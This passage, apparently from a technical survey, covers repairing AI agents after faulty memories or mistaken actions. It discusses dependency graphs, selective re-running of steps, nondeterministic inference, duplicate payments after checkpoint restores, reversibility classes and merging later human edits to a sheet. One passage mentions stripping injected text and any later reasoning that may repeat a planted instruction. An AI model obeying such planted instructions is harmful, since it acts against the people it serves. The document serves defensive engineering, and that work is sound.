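1. The agent claimed that Harbor Foods gets 30% off, citing N and the colleague's request.
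2. It claimed that the renewal is in June, citing K.
3. It planned to calculate the price at 30% off, citing step 1.
4. It called a pricing tool.
5. The tool returned $700.
6. The agent answered "$700 a month", citing step 5.
7. It saved note D, "Harbor Foods renews at $700 a month", citing steps 1 and 5.

The repair sorts these items into sets. In the definitions, T is the set of steps in the session and "\\" means "except".

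| Set | Definition | In this session |
|---|---|---|
| F | The faulty memories that someone has identified | N |
| A₀ | Everything reachable from F along dependency links, including F | N, steps 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, D |
| P_sup | Members of A₀ that have trusted support from elsewhere | D |
| A = A₀ \\ P_sup | The unsupported items | N, steps 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 |
| M_del = F | Memories to delete | N |
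| M_quar | Unsupported derived memories to quarantine because they repeat a fact specific to the fault | None |
| V_inv = A ∩ T | Steps whose old outputs the agent may no longer use | Steps 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 |
| A_ans | Members of V_inv that could have influenced the final answer | Steps 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 |
| V_replay | A_ans, the final answer and any invalid steps they require, with tool results refreshed by repeating the call | Steps 1, 3, 4 and 6 |
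| V_preserve = T \\ (V_inv ∪ V_replay) | Steps to reuse as they are | Step 2 |

The agent then redoes steps 1, 3, 4 and 6 without N, reusing the claim about June. If it can look up the correct discount, it should answer $900.

But the repair leaves note D in place. A derived memory counts as supported if its sources lead back to anything trusted, including a user's request, and D came partly from step 1, which cited the colleague's request. Even a stricter rule about support would not remove D, because the software quarantines a memory only if it contains a number, date, identifier or status word that appears in the faulty memory and in no clean one. D contains $700 but not the 30% from the faulty memory. The repair also doesn't redo step 7, because that step came after the answer. The next time someone asks about Harbor Foods, the agent may find D and answer $700 again.

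### When one surviving source is too few

Checking for independent support is meant to save correct work. If the agent had found a 30% discount in both N and Harbor Foods' signed contract, deleting N would be no reason to discard the price. Wang and colleagues therefore keep a claim, plan or answer if it cites at least one source, other than the user's messages, that is neither faulty nor affected.

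Under this rule, a bad plan can survive the repair. Suppose step 3 had been "quote 30% off, starting in June", citing both claims. The claim about June is clean, so the repair would treat the whole plan as supported. The tool call and its result inherit the plan's status, so the $700 would be kept as reliable context for the new answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem with a similar example, in which a plan that sets both a destination and a budget survives if one sound source supports the destination.

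The graph doesn't distinguish between two sources that each prove the same thing and two sources that a plan needs together. One remedy would be to split plans into separate decisions and check the support for each. Older AI programs called truth maintenance systems recorded the justification for each conclusion and withdrew the conclusion when its justification failed. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, adapt this idea to agent memory. When a fact changes, their system keeps the claims that relied on it but marks them as needing verification. This would suit the plan for June better than accepting or rejecting all of it. In their 300-question test, switching off this marking raised the number of wrong answers from 3 to 11, though the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers supplied the dependency links themselves.

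### Correct once, then wrong again

Wang, Yu and colleagues tested their selective repair method on 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support, into which they had inserted faulty memories. With GPT-4o, it produced a correct answer in 85.3% of cases. The best alternative, in which a language model read the failed session and decided what to delete and redo, reached 77.3%. Both methods kept all the correct memories, but the selective method used 41.8% fewer model calls. Wiping the whole memory led to a correct answer in 40.7% of cases.

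One shopping case shows why the repair has to redo tool calls. A false memory put one shop's price at $88.67, so the agent recommended a competitor at $66.95. Deleting the false price did not give the agent the true one, so the selective repair called the price-comparison tool again and found the product at the first shop for $63.99. All the alternatives failed this case.

The experimenters then loaded only the repaired memory into a fresh agent and asked the last question again. This time, 26.6% of the answers that selective repair had corrected were wrong, compared with 12.1% for the model-planned repair.

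| Model | Repair | Correct immediately, of 150 | Still correct with a fresh agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Selective | 128 | 94 |
| GPT-4o | Planned by a model | 116 | 102 |
| GPT-4o | Selective deletion, but redoing nearly every step | 126 | 117 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | Selective | 110 | 100 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | Planned by a model | 111 | 99 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Selective | 99 | 93 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Planned by a model | 92 | 74 |

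With GPT-4o, the model-planned repair therefore left more cases fixed for good, although selective repair corrected more answers at first. Of the 34 relapses, 25 were in cases with stale memories, where a failed update had left the old fact in place and the new one unsaved. Deleting the old fact removes the error but does not supply the new fact. During the repair, the model could answer correctly because it could still read the user's earlier messages, but the fresh agent had only the memory. Wang and colleagues count an answer that lacks an expected fact as a relapse, even if the old error doesn't return.

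The ablations, which removed one part of the method at a time, support this explanation. When the repair made the same deletions but redid nearly every step, including the memory writes, relapses fell to 7.1%, but each case took 24.0 model calls instead of 5.7. Removing the planner and quarantining every derived memory raised relapses to 43.0%, although this version also redid different steps. Missing facts therefore seem to have caused more relapses than leftover bad ones.

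The lenient support check contributed surprisingly little to relapse. It kept 141 of the 143 derived memories it examined, but removing it left the relapse rate almost unchanged, at 26.5%. Removing it also raised immediate success slightly, to 88.0%, but required more model calls and lost a few correct memories. Leftover copies do cause relapse in some cases. In one travel case, the model-planned repair corrected an airline from Qantas to ANA in the answer but left a summary that still said Qantas, and the error returned.

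With Gemini and Qwen, selective repair had a lower relapse rate than model-planned repair. Selective repair redid the same share of steps with all three models, so the difference probably came from what the models wrote when they redid those steps. Wang and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so small differences, such as Gemini's 110 against 111, mean little.

A second test used 50 cases adapted from LongMemEval-V2, a collection of long agent sessions. Most contained several false memories that reinforced one another. Selective repair corrected 68.0%, compared with 54.0% for the next best method, which redid everything from the step judged most likely to have caused the failure. Only 5.9% of the corrected answers failed again. But all the faults in this set were false memories, which had caused no relapses in the first test, so the result doesn't show that the problem with failed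 updates is solved.

### Withdrawing everything first

A safer default is to withdraw everything derived from a bad item and return each derived item to use only after rebuilding and checking it. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach when a source changes or disappears. It rebuilds an item only after rebuilding any affected items it needs, and it weighs the value of each repair against the work it requires. It would withdraw the Harbor Foods price at once because the price was derived from the bad note, even if other sources supported it.

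With complete dependency links, this design leaves no affected item in use, whereas six existing memory systems left 69.8% to 94.3% of affected items available. On a set of tool-use tasks, Zhao and colleagues' system restored 91–94% as many items as an attempt to repair everything, at 57–66% of the cost. But even repairing everything restored less than half of what could in principle be rebuilt. After deletions, their system restored only 22.4%, and 5.1% on a second set of tasks, often because the items could not be rebuilt without the deleted source. An agent repaired this way would be less likely to repeat a mistake, but it would also have forgotten more. The system repairs memories and saved procedures but does not change the failed session's plans and answers.

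### Rebuilding a value or looking it up again

Rewriting a memory helps only if the model gets the new value right. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured noticing a change separately from producing the correct value. Some of its test memories had to be calculated from many records, such as a list of people the user had met at least a certain number of times. After the definitions of these memories changed, a memory system that noticed almost every change still got only 6.7% of the affected values right when a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, recomputed them. A system that never noticed the changes got 7.5% right.

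Better models and ordinary code both improved accuracy. When given all the relevant records, Claude Sonnet 5.5 correctly recomputed 91.8% of such values after the records changed. Having Qwen write a program to calculate the value also worked much better than asking it for the value directly. For a note such as "12 customers get more than the standard discount", a repair should therefore query the sheet instead of having the model count again.

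The company could also avoid the problem by having the agent look up current information each time. *When Evidence Changes* (Chu, 2026) compared the total tokens needed to maintain memories with those needed to reread the sources, using short hospital records and two 7-billion-parameter models. After a change, repairing only the affected memories used 5 to 10 times fewer tokens than rebuilding all of them. But when the tokens for creating and using the memories were included, every memory system used at least twice as many as rereading the records. With records of about 10,000 tokens, memory used fewer tokens overall than rereading everything after 2 to 14 uses, but rereading only the relevant sources still used the fewest. The standard discount is one cell or one line of a policy, so the agent has little reason to remember it.

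### What the repair needs before it starts

Both Uyar and Wang's team gave their software the correct roots, but a company would often have to guess them. Wang's method also has the limitation that it accepts only memories as roots, so the company could name the 30% note as a root but not the step where the agent misread the price memo.

The dependency links also have to be nearly complete, because one missing link can hide an item and everything derived from it. When Zhao and colleagues deleted 1% of the links at random, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use, and deleting 5% left 61.8%. NeuroTaint, the link-inferring tool described earlier, missed 13 of 200 real influences (6.5%). Missed influences and deleted links are different measures, but a miss rate like that would probably leave much of the damage in place.

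Finally, these methods change what the agent remembers and answers but don't reverse what it has already done elsewhere. Uyar's test agent could only read files. Wang and colleagues repeat a tool call that has side effects only if the tool can be reset, can run twice safely or has a way to offset the first call. In *MemTX* (2026), by Li, Wang and colleagues, withdrawing a belief triggers a search for the actions that relied on it. The software logs a request to offset the reversible ones and records the others as leaked. If the first agent had already emailed the $700 price to Harbor Foods, the company could see from this record which customer to contact.

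## Re-running steps when the model does not repeat itself

To correct the Harbor Foods price, the repair has to run the model again, and the output may differ even with the same context. The repair also changes the context on purpose, so it has to work out what the agent would have done if the root action had never happened.

### Why the same prompt can give different replies

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token, so the reply should be the same every time.

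In practice, adding the same numbers in a different order often gives a different total, because computers round their results. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit number format widely used to run models. The next number after 1 that BF16 can represent is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time leaves the total at 1, because each is too small to round it up.

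The order of such additions depends on how the GPU, the processor that runs the model, divides up the work. The rounding can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied. In one run that Yuan and colleagues examined, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The two replies diverged from there, since each token depends on the ones before it.

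Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 in 12 set-ups, varying the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the number of requests processed together. When one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model ran in the 16-bit format BF16, over 90% of its answers to a set of math problems diverged between set-ups. With the 32-bit format FP32, which rounds much more finely, only 2.2% did. On a harder test of 30 problems, the model's accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups.

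People who use a model through a company's online service can't control these conditions. Willison (2025) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which found that replies vary mainly because the load on the server varies. The server processes requests in batches, and the size of a batch affects how the server splits up the sums. A reply can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. Chugh's *Batch-Invariant Kernels* describes the lab's test, in which 1,000 replies to one prompt were identical for 102 tokens, after which 992 continued one way and 8 another.

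A repair may also take place months after the original run, when the model has changed. OpenAI's *Changelog* for November 2026 lists `chat-latest`, a name whose underlying model the company updates regularly. Companies also retire models. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*, and requests to it now return an error. A company whose agent ran on that model in July can still read the recorded replies, but would normally need a different model to produce new ones.

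Sometimes the prompt changes without anyone noticing. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When the tests ran past midnight, the changed date alone caused divergence of up to 37.6% between GPUs in cases that otherwise had none. A repair tool would have to supply the date of the original run.

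### Making a run repeatable

The simplest way to reproduce a model's reply is to save it and return the saved copy. This works with any provider, even after the model is no longer available. The alternative is deterministic inference, which means running the model so that the same input always produces the same output.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, an open-source program for running models. The mode builds on code from Thinking Machines Lab that splits up sums the same way whatever the batch size. In tests with 50 trials each, an 8-billion-parameter model produced up to 18 different outputs in the normal mode and only one in the deterministic mode. The mode also works above temperature 0 if the user supplies a seed, a number from which the software derives its random choices. Runs took about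 34% longer on average with the faster two of the three versions tested, and LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a similar mode in another popular program. That mode is still in beta, but its developers have checked it on large open models such as DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss-120b.

These modes deal with batch size, but a different type of GPU can still change the result. Yuan and colleagues' remedy, LayerCast, stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It reduced divergence to below 3.4% of answers and used 34% less memory than 32 bits throughout. LayerCast makes rounding errors smaller but doesn't fix the order of the additions, so near-ties can still flip occasionally. Cooper and colleagues fixed the order as well. In seven test calculations, their results matched to the last bit on three generations of Nvidia GPU,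 while LayerCast's never matched on all three. Their method was also 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. It covers only the model's linear layers, which do most of the calculation, so the other parts could still vary between GPUs.

A company can use these methods only if it runs the model itself or its provider does so on its behalf. The large commercial services offer less:

- OpenAI's documentation describes a seed setting that makes a "best effort" at repeatable replies, along with a fingerprint that changes when the company reconfigures its servers. If the seed, the fingerprint and the request all match, the outputs will "mostly be identical".
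- Microsoft, which offers the same setting, warns that replies can vary even then, and that longer ones vary more.
- In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user reports that the setting is deprecated in the older of two interfaces and missing from the newer one.
- Anthropic rejects any temperature other than the default on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to many models, lists the same restriction for Claude Fable 5.1.

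A company using one of these Claude models can't even set the temperature to 0, so for most companies, recording is the only dependable way to repeat a step exactly.

### A history that never happened

A recording cannot supply the corrected Harbor Foods price, because the model produced the saved reply from a prompt that contained the note about 30%, and nobody has run the prompt without it. Deterministic inference can make the answer to the new prompt repeatable, but that answer still depends on an arbitrary seed. A different seed might have given a different, equally legitimate answer.

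The repair therefore has no single correct history to aim for. It has a distribution of histories, some more likely than others. Let x be everything the repair keeps that came from outside the agent, such as the users' requests and the clean documents. A history h is the sequence of the agent's replies, y₁ to yₙ, and the model produces each reply yₜ from the context cₜ that the runtime had assembled by then. If tools always return the same result for the same call in the same state, the probability of a history without the root is

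Q(h) = p(y₁ | c₁) × p(y₂ | c₂) × … × p(yₙ | cₙ),

where the contexts contain only x, the earlier replies in h and the results of their tool calls. The root and its effects appear nowhere in them. One re-run gives one sample from Q.

In most of these histories, the agent would look up the 10% discount and quote Harbor Foods $900. In a few, it might ask the manager first or make an arithmetic mistake unrelated to the note. A re-run could produce any of these outcomes. If it produces the arithmetic mistake, the repair has removed the root's influence, but the customer still gets a wrong price. Someone or something therefore has to check that the new answer is correct, as well as that it doesn't depend on the old error.

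Re-running a step several times gives a better idea of the distribution of its answers, but ruling out unusual ones takes many re-runs. If the agent gives a different answer 26% of the time, ten re-runs will still all agree about one time in twenty. Agents can vary more than that. In Luan and colleagues' experiment, over half of the attempts to repeat a successful run failed. The company also can't keep re-running the step until it gets an answer it likes and then describe that as what the agent would have done. Choosing the best of several answers may be sensible, but the company should be clear that it made the choice itself.

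Under this definition, a repair may keep a step's old reply if the step would have had the same context without the root, because that reply is already a sample from the right distribution. Asking the model again costs money and doesn't make the result more correct. It can also cause harm, since people may have relied on the old reply.

### Choosing between reuse and regeneration

The repair goes through the steps in order. If the inputs that mattered to a step are the same in the repaired history, it reuses the recorded reply. Otherwise it has the model generate a new reply and treats any differences as changed inputs for later steps. Retro also tests for equivalent inputs, but here the inputs that mattered are much harder to identify.

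The repair can't rely on an exact comparison of the old and new prompts. An agent's request usually contains the whole session so far, so removing one line changes the text of every later request. Fingerprints computed from those requests, like the ones in *AgentEvolver*, would change too. The repair would then regenerate everything after the root, which is what a rollback does.

| Step by the second agent | Same prompt once 30% becomes 10%? | Did an input that mattered change? | What the repair should do |
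|---|---|---|---|
| Write the 12 quotes | No | Yes, the discounts | Regenerate |
| Book a meeting room | No | No, it depended on the calendar | Reuse |
| Correct the delivery schedule | No | No, it depended on the delivery dates | Reuse |
| Choose who gets the spring promotion | No | Yes, the discounts | Regenerate |

The third column has to come from the dependency graph, which has the gaps described earlier. Where the graph leaves doubt, the repair should regenerate the model's reply, as long as the new reply can't have any effect outside the repair until someone has checked it.

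Deleting a bad line from the context before re-running a step can cause an error on some newer Anthropic models. When a model reasons before it replies, the agent's software sends that reasoning back with later requests so that the model can build on it. Anthropic returns the reasoning as encrypted "thinking blocks", and according to its *Preserved thinking*, these newer models return an error if anything before a thinking block has changed. The rule covers every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and accounts created since August 31, 2026 on four other models. Anthropic introduced it to stop people from extracting the reasoning to train rival models.

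Developers can have the service drop the affected blocks instead. Anthropic's developer documentation, also titled *Preserved thinking*, says that anyone who removes injected text from a session should also remove all the reasoning after it. This is a sensible precaution for a repair, because the later reasoning may repeat the planted instruction and nobody can read an encrypted block to check. But it also removes the reasoning behind the room booking and the delivery schedule. The agent then continues from a context that a clean run would not have produced, because a clean run would have had its own reasoning, so the new reply is only an approximate sample from Q. Anthropic also warns that dropping blocks can greatly increase the number of tokens the model writes.

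Every regenerated step can also change the history for reasons unrelated to the root. Suppose a repair regenerates 20 steps, and each has a 5% chance of coming out differently even though its relevant inputs are the same. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 20 match the original is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If the repair reuses 16 of them and regenerates only 4, the chance rises to 0.95^4, or about 81%.

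Real steps are not independent, because a different reply at one step changes the context of the next. If they were independent, an average of 1 step in 20 would differ. If the first difference changed every step after it, the average would be nearly 8 in 20. The chance that all 20 steps match would still be 36%, provided that 5% is the chance of a new difference when every earlier step has matched. The 5% is only an illustration, and the actual figure would vary with the model and the task.

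Many of these differences don't matter, such as a corrected quote to a customer that begins with "Hello" instead of "Dear". But the agent giving a file a new name matters if colleagues have already linked to the old one, much as Alice's new user number mattered in Retro.

### Restores that repeat a payment

A new ID can also make an outside service carry out the same request twice. Many services prevent accidental repeats by requiring a unique ID with each request. If a second request arrives with the same ID, the service returns the earlier result instead of repeating the action. This works well for an ordinary program, which can save the ID and send it again.

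*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this protection fails with agents. An agent makes up an ID and transfers $500 to Bob. The next tool it calls returns a faulty response, and the agent crashes. The runtime restores a checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent, which has no record of it, makes the transfer again with a new ID. Because the IDs differ, the bank treats the two transfers as separate payments and sends Bob $1,000 in total.

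Zheng and colleagues tested this with the coding tool Claude Code, running the open model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank that rejected repeated IDs. All 10 trials with a restore produced a duplicate, and none of the 10 trials without a restore did. The comparison shows that the restore caused the duplicates, but the 100% rate is a poor guide to how often this happens in everyday use, because it comes from ten trials of one model in a scenario built to expose the problem. The researchers also looked at 12 agent frameworks and found user reports of resent emails, repeated charges and tools that ran twice. None of the frameworks guaranteed that a call would take effect exactly once. A restored agent can also lose its record of having used a one-time approval, so the service that checks approvals should keep its own record.

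Deterministic inference would not solve this for selective repair. If the model had written the old ID, it might reproduce it given exactly the same context after the restore, but a repair changes the context. It would be safer for the runtime to create the IDs, log them, and resend the original whenever the rest of the call is unchanged.

ACRFence, the remedy that Zheng and colleagues propose, sits between the agent and its tools and records every call that can't be undone. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the recorded ones. It is supposed to ignore details that naturally change, such as IDs and timestamps, and focus on those that indicate the agent's intention, such as the amount and the recipient. If the intention is the same, ACRFence returns the recorded response without running the call again, which the researchers call a replay. If it is different,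 ACRFence blocks the call, shows the earlier record, and requires an explicit decision to start a new branch of the history, called a fork.

This would suit the second agent's quotes. Suppose the repair regenerates all 12, and one comes out at the old price because that customer had a separate agreement. ACRFence would recognize that email as a repeat and not send it again. Each quote with a new price would need a fork, so the company could send a correction instead of a second, contradictory quote.

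Zheng and colleagues demonstrated the failure but did not build a fix. They acknowledge that the model doing the comparison could make mistakes, and some cases would be hard for anyone to judge. If the agent owes Bob two separate payments of $500, for example, a replay would suppress the second unless the call included another detail, such as an invoice number, to show that it is new.

### Recomputing only what a correction affects

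Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) built and tested REVISE, a system that applies a version of the reuse-or-regenerate rule when a user changes a request while the agent is still working on it. The agent's work is a graph of steps, each of which might call a model, run a tool or decide which step comes next. REVISE may reuse a step's result only if four things are still valid: the data the step read, the decision that led to it, the steps it built on, and any effect it would have on the outside world.

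REVISE passes the data through a wrapper that records every field a step reads. If a step goes through a whole list, the wrapper records that the step depended on which items were in the list. On the customer sheet, changing one discount would therefore affect only the steps that read that cell, while adding a customer would affect any step that had gone through all the customers.

When a revision arrives, REVISE finds the steps that read the changed fields and everything that followed from them. It stops the affected steps that are running, holds back those that haven't started, and recomputes the ones that the revised task still needs. Unaffected steps continue or keep their results. Before any result becomes final, REVISE checks it again in case another revision has arrived, and holds back the effects of tool calls until that check succeeds.

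If the record of reads is incomplete, REVISE redoes more steps, because it never treats a missing link as proof that a step is safe to keep. When it can identify only the earliest step that might be affected, it redoes everything from there. When it can't identify even that, it starts again from the beginning.

Qi and colleagues tried REVISE on two existing agent applications, one built with LangGraph and one with LLMCompiler, using the open model Qwen3-14B.

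| Savings with REVISE | Compared with a full restart | Compared with redoing everything from the earliest conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls, LangGraph application | 56.0% | 43.6% |
| Model calls, LLMCompiler application | 40.6% | 31.3% |
| Tokens, LLMCompiler application | 7.9% | 5.8% |

In the second application, the savings in tokens are much smaller than the savings in calls, so counting only calls can overstate how much selective repair saves. Users would also notice little difference in speed, since the median time to finish in the LangGraph application was only 5.9% shorter than when the system redid everything from the earliest conflict.

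The savings also depended heavily on how complete the records were. In a separate test with 12,000 runs, REVISE recomputed 50.0% of the active work with complete records, 81.7% with half of them, and 100% with none. Losing half the records eliminated nearly two-thirds of the savings.

The final result was correct in all 15,939 runs of the main evaluation, meaning it matched the result of a run that used the latest version of the request from the start. Most of these were load tests, but 300 used deliberately awkward sequences of events, such as a revision arriving just as a result was becoming final. Retinraj's repairs, by contrast, often left plans wrong. But REVISE had an easier task because the applications passed named fields to each step, so the wrapper could track every read, whereas Retinraj's agents chose what to look up and a model had to infer the links afterwards.

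The tests also avoided most of the variation described above. Qi and colleagues ran the model at temperature 0 with fixed seeds, and replies in the LangGraph application averaged only 8 tokens, which left little room for them to vary. The results are good evidence that REVISE picks the right steps to redo, but they don't show what happens when a redone step produces a long reply that differs from the original.

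Selective repair may also save less on ordinary work. Qi and colleagues examined 30 messages that users sent while a coding agent was still busy, and judged 20 to be revisions. Only 6 of the 20 seemed to leave a separate branch of the work untouched. Ten required redoing most of the work after a certain point, and 3 affected a single chain of steps or the whole task. The researchers didn't choose the messages to be representative, so these proportions are only a rough guide.

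REVISE deals with users who change their minds, not with attacks or misbehaving agents. A revision specifies exactly which field has changed, and it usually arrives within seconds or minutes, before much of the work has become final. For the customer sheet, someone would first have to find the misreading of the price memo and express it as a change to a field, such as "standard discount: 10%". The first agent would also need to have worked in separate steps with named inputs. If it did everything in one long conversation, each step's input would have been the whole conversation, so REVISE would redo everything after the mistake.

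## Keeping the later work of people and other agents

A repair can run a model again and re-apply what the colleague typed, but it can't re-run the colleague's decision to negotiate three customers down to a 25% discount. Asking the colleague to decide again doesn't help much either. They have now spoken to the customers and know about the mistake, so they won't decide as they would have with an undamaged sheet.

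### Three kinds of later edit

Edits to unrelated cells, such as the five phone numbers, can stay. An edit to a cell the agent also changed needs more care. Suppose a signed contract arrives after the agent's bulk edit, and the colleague types the contract's 12% over the agent's 30%. The contract would have specified 12% whatever the cell contained, so the 12% should stay. Under the rule in *Baseline* (2025), which describes a data versioning system, undoing an operation should produce what would have happened if that operation had never occurred and all the later ones still had. Undoing a write that someone has since overwritten, such as the agent's 30%, should therefore have no effect.

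The negotiated 25% also replaced the agent's 30%, so the same rule would keep it without review. But the rule is based on the assumption that the later operations would have happened anyway. The negotiations wouldn't have, and the 25% is a decision made from a false value. Such decisions can also affect cells that the agent never touched. For example, the colleague might have cancelled free delivery for two other customers because 30% off seemed generous enough.

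A program can't tell these cases apart using only the sheet. The 12% and the 25% are both numbers that someone typed over 30%, and the cancelled deliveries look as unrelated to the discounts as the phone numbers do.

### Merging the customer sheet

Programmers combine separate changes to one file with a three-way merge, which compares two edited versions with the version they both started from. The same comparison can remove a bad edit. For each cell, the repair needs the value before the agent's edit, the value just after it, and the value now. It then applies these rules:

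- If the agent didn't change the cell, keep the current value.
- If the agent changed it and its value is still there, put the old value back.
- If someone has already put the old value back, do nothing.
- If the cell now contains anything else, ask a person.

| Cells | Before the agent's edit | Just after it | Now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 discounts | 10% | 30% | 30% | Return to 10% |
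| 3 discounts | 10% | 30% | 25% | Ask a person |
| 5 phone numbers | Old number | Old number | Corrected number | Keep the correction |

The size of the unit that the repair compares greatly affects how many decisions are left to a person. If it compares whole rows, it finds that 8 of the 40 rows have changed since the agent's edit, and a person has to decide what to do with all 8.

| Method | Discounts returned to 10% | Later row edits lost | Rows to ask about |
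|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole sheet | 40 | 8 | 0 |
| Undo by row | 32 | 0 | 8 |
| Undo by cell | 37 | 0 | 3 |

The whole-sheet restore needs no review because it overwrites everything, including the three negotiated discounts. Undoing by row is safe but slow, because five customers keep the wrong 30% until someone checks their rows and sees that only a phone number changed. If most reviews are as unnecessary as those five, people may also start approving undos without reading the rows.

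Even the cell-by-cell method makes two kinds of mistake. Suppose the colleague saw one customer's 30%, promised it to the customer by phone, and left the cell unchanged. The cell still contains the agent's value, so the repair returns it to 10% and breaks the promise. The method also leaves the two deliveries cancelled, because the agent never changed those cells.

A repair could catch more of these cases with a record of what the colleague had looked at, but a sheet's version history usually records edits, not views. A simpler precaution is to tell everyone who used the sheet that week which discounts were wrong, so they can reconsider their own decisions. Retro notifies its users in a similar way.

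### What to ask the colleague

A person has to decide what to do about the three flagged discounts because the sheet doesn't show what the colleague said, whether each customer accepted, or how much the company values each customer's goodwill. Returning a customer to 10% may break an agreement, while keeping 25% gives away 15 percentage points that the company never meant to offer. A compromise may also be possible, such as honoring the 25% until the contract comes up for renewal.

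A button labelled "Restore 10%?" would hide the most important fact, which is that someone chose the 25%. For each customer, the repair should show:

- the 10%, the 30% and the 25%, with the time of each and who entered it
- the reason for the repair, namely that the agent misread a price memo
- any price that the customer has already received
- other work that uses the discount, such as an invoice or a renewal plan
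- what will happen next under each choice, for example a new quote or a correction

The question should go to the colleague who negotiated the discount, or to someone with authority to overrule the agreement. Until that person answers, the repair should leave the 25% discount unchanged and hold back new quotes to the customer.

### Saving the old value first

The merge depends on the old values that the runtime saved before each change. Sah and colleagues call this saved information a witness in EvoUndo, their system for agents that modify their own set-up. If an agent raises a timeout from 30 seconds to 60, the witness contains the old value of 30 and the fact that the setting already existed. The recovery needs the second fact because it restores settings that already existed but deletes ones that the agent created. Some changes also create things such as network connections, which EvoUndo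 records while the change runs so that the recovery can close them.

A model decides what the witness contains and writes the recovery program. EvoUndo tests the program from many starting states before it accepts the change. Of 478 changes that improved the agent, 197 failed this check. When the model could use only a basic set of recovery steps, retries with ordinary feedback fixed none of the 197. With a larger set that could also restore files and the order of items in a list, the model fixed 180.

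The selective-undo test described earlier also covered EvoUndo's own recovery programs and a restore of the whole setup. A recovery counted as successful only if it removed the effects of the earlier change, kept those of the later one, and altered nothing else.

| Method | Later change in a different part | Later change in the same part | Average storage per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole set-up | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 | 1,165 bytes |
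| Restore only what the earlier change touched | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 | 178 bytes |
| EvoUndo | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 | 394 bytes |

The simpler method, which Sah and colleagues call an effect-scoped snapshot, did better than EvoUndo in both columns. EvoUndo never succeeded on a task where the snapshot failed. Sah and colleagues intend EvoUndo for cases where software can't simply restore a saved copy, but they acknowledge that this test doesn't show an advantage in those cases.

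The results in the "same part" column are worse than they look, because the later change in these tasks affected only a different item in the same container, such as another entry at the end of a list. These tasks resemble the phone numbers, which share a row with the wrong discounts, more than the 30% and the 25%, which compete for a single value. A likely reason for the failures is that restoring an old list also removes whatever someone has added since. If so, recording individual items could fix many of these cases, just as undoing by cell keeps the phone numbers. It would not settle cases in which two changes compete for the same value.

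Sah and colleagues also released EvoUndo as a package for agents that change files, databases and other outside state. According to its documentation, the package can undo one agent's changes while preserving independent changes by others, and it blocks the undo if later operations conflict with it. The documentation has no figures on how often the package does either correctly.

### Five classes of reversibility

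Whether an action can be undone depends partly on the tool. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five classes.

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested rule for the agent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act freely | Reading the sheet |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the recorded state | Act, then notify | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
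| R2, compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Creating a database table, which someone can delete later |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Changing who has access to the sheet |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing would be enough | Never act without authorization | Emailing a price to a customer |

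An action is R1 only if the old state is recorded in full, the agent can restore it without anyone's help, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. The bulk edit stopped meeting the last condition when the second agent emailed its quotes.

Few tools meet all three. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. They put 333 in R0 and only 31 in R1. Sufi later reviewed those 31 with AI assistance, kept only one in R1, and moved the other 30 to classes that are harder to reverse. The labels are drafts, and across all classes the review's ratings matched only 75 of the 148 it covered. The disagreement shows how much a class depends on assumptions about who might have seen a change and who can reverse it.

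### Undo commands that erase later work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether three undo methods preserve later edits. In each test, a program standing in for the agent changed a text file, and sometimes a second edit followed. They then tried to undo the first change with one of the methods.

| Later edit | Restore the saved file | Restore only if the file is unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
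| None | Works | Works | Works |
| In another paragraph | Erases the later edit | Stops and leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the later one |
| On the same line | Erases the later edit | Stops and leaves the file alone | Stops and leaves the file alone |

Each method gave the same result on all four test files. The files differed only in their characters and line endings, so this is closer to one demonstration than to four. Stopping protects the later edit, but the agent's mistake stays in the file until someone fixes it.

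Waghmare and Sufi recommend measuring both whether a repair has removed the agent's mistake and whether later work has survived, because a repair can do the first without the second. In one of the database tests, the agent created a table and someone then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly the state it was in before the agent acted, but it also destroyed the new row. A check that only compared the database with its earlier state would have counted this as a perfect recovery.

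A database command can include the second check. For one customer's discount, it might be:

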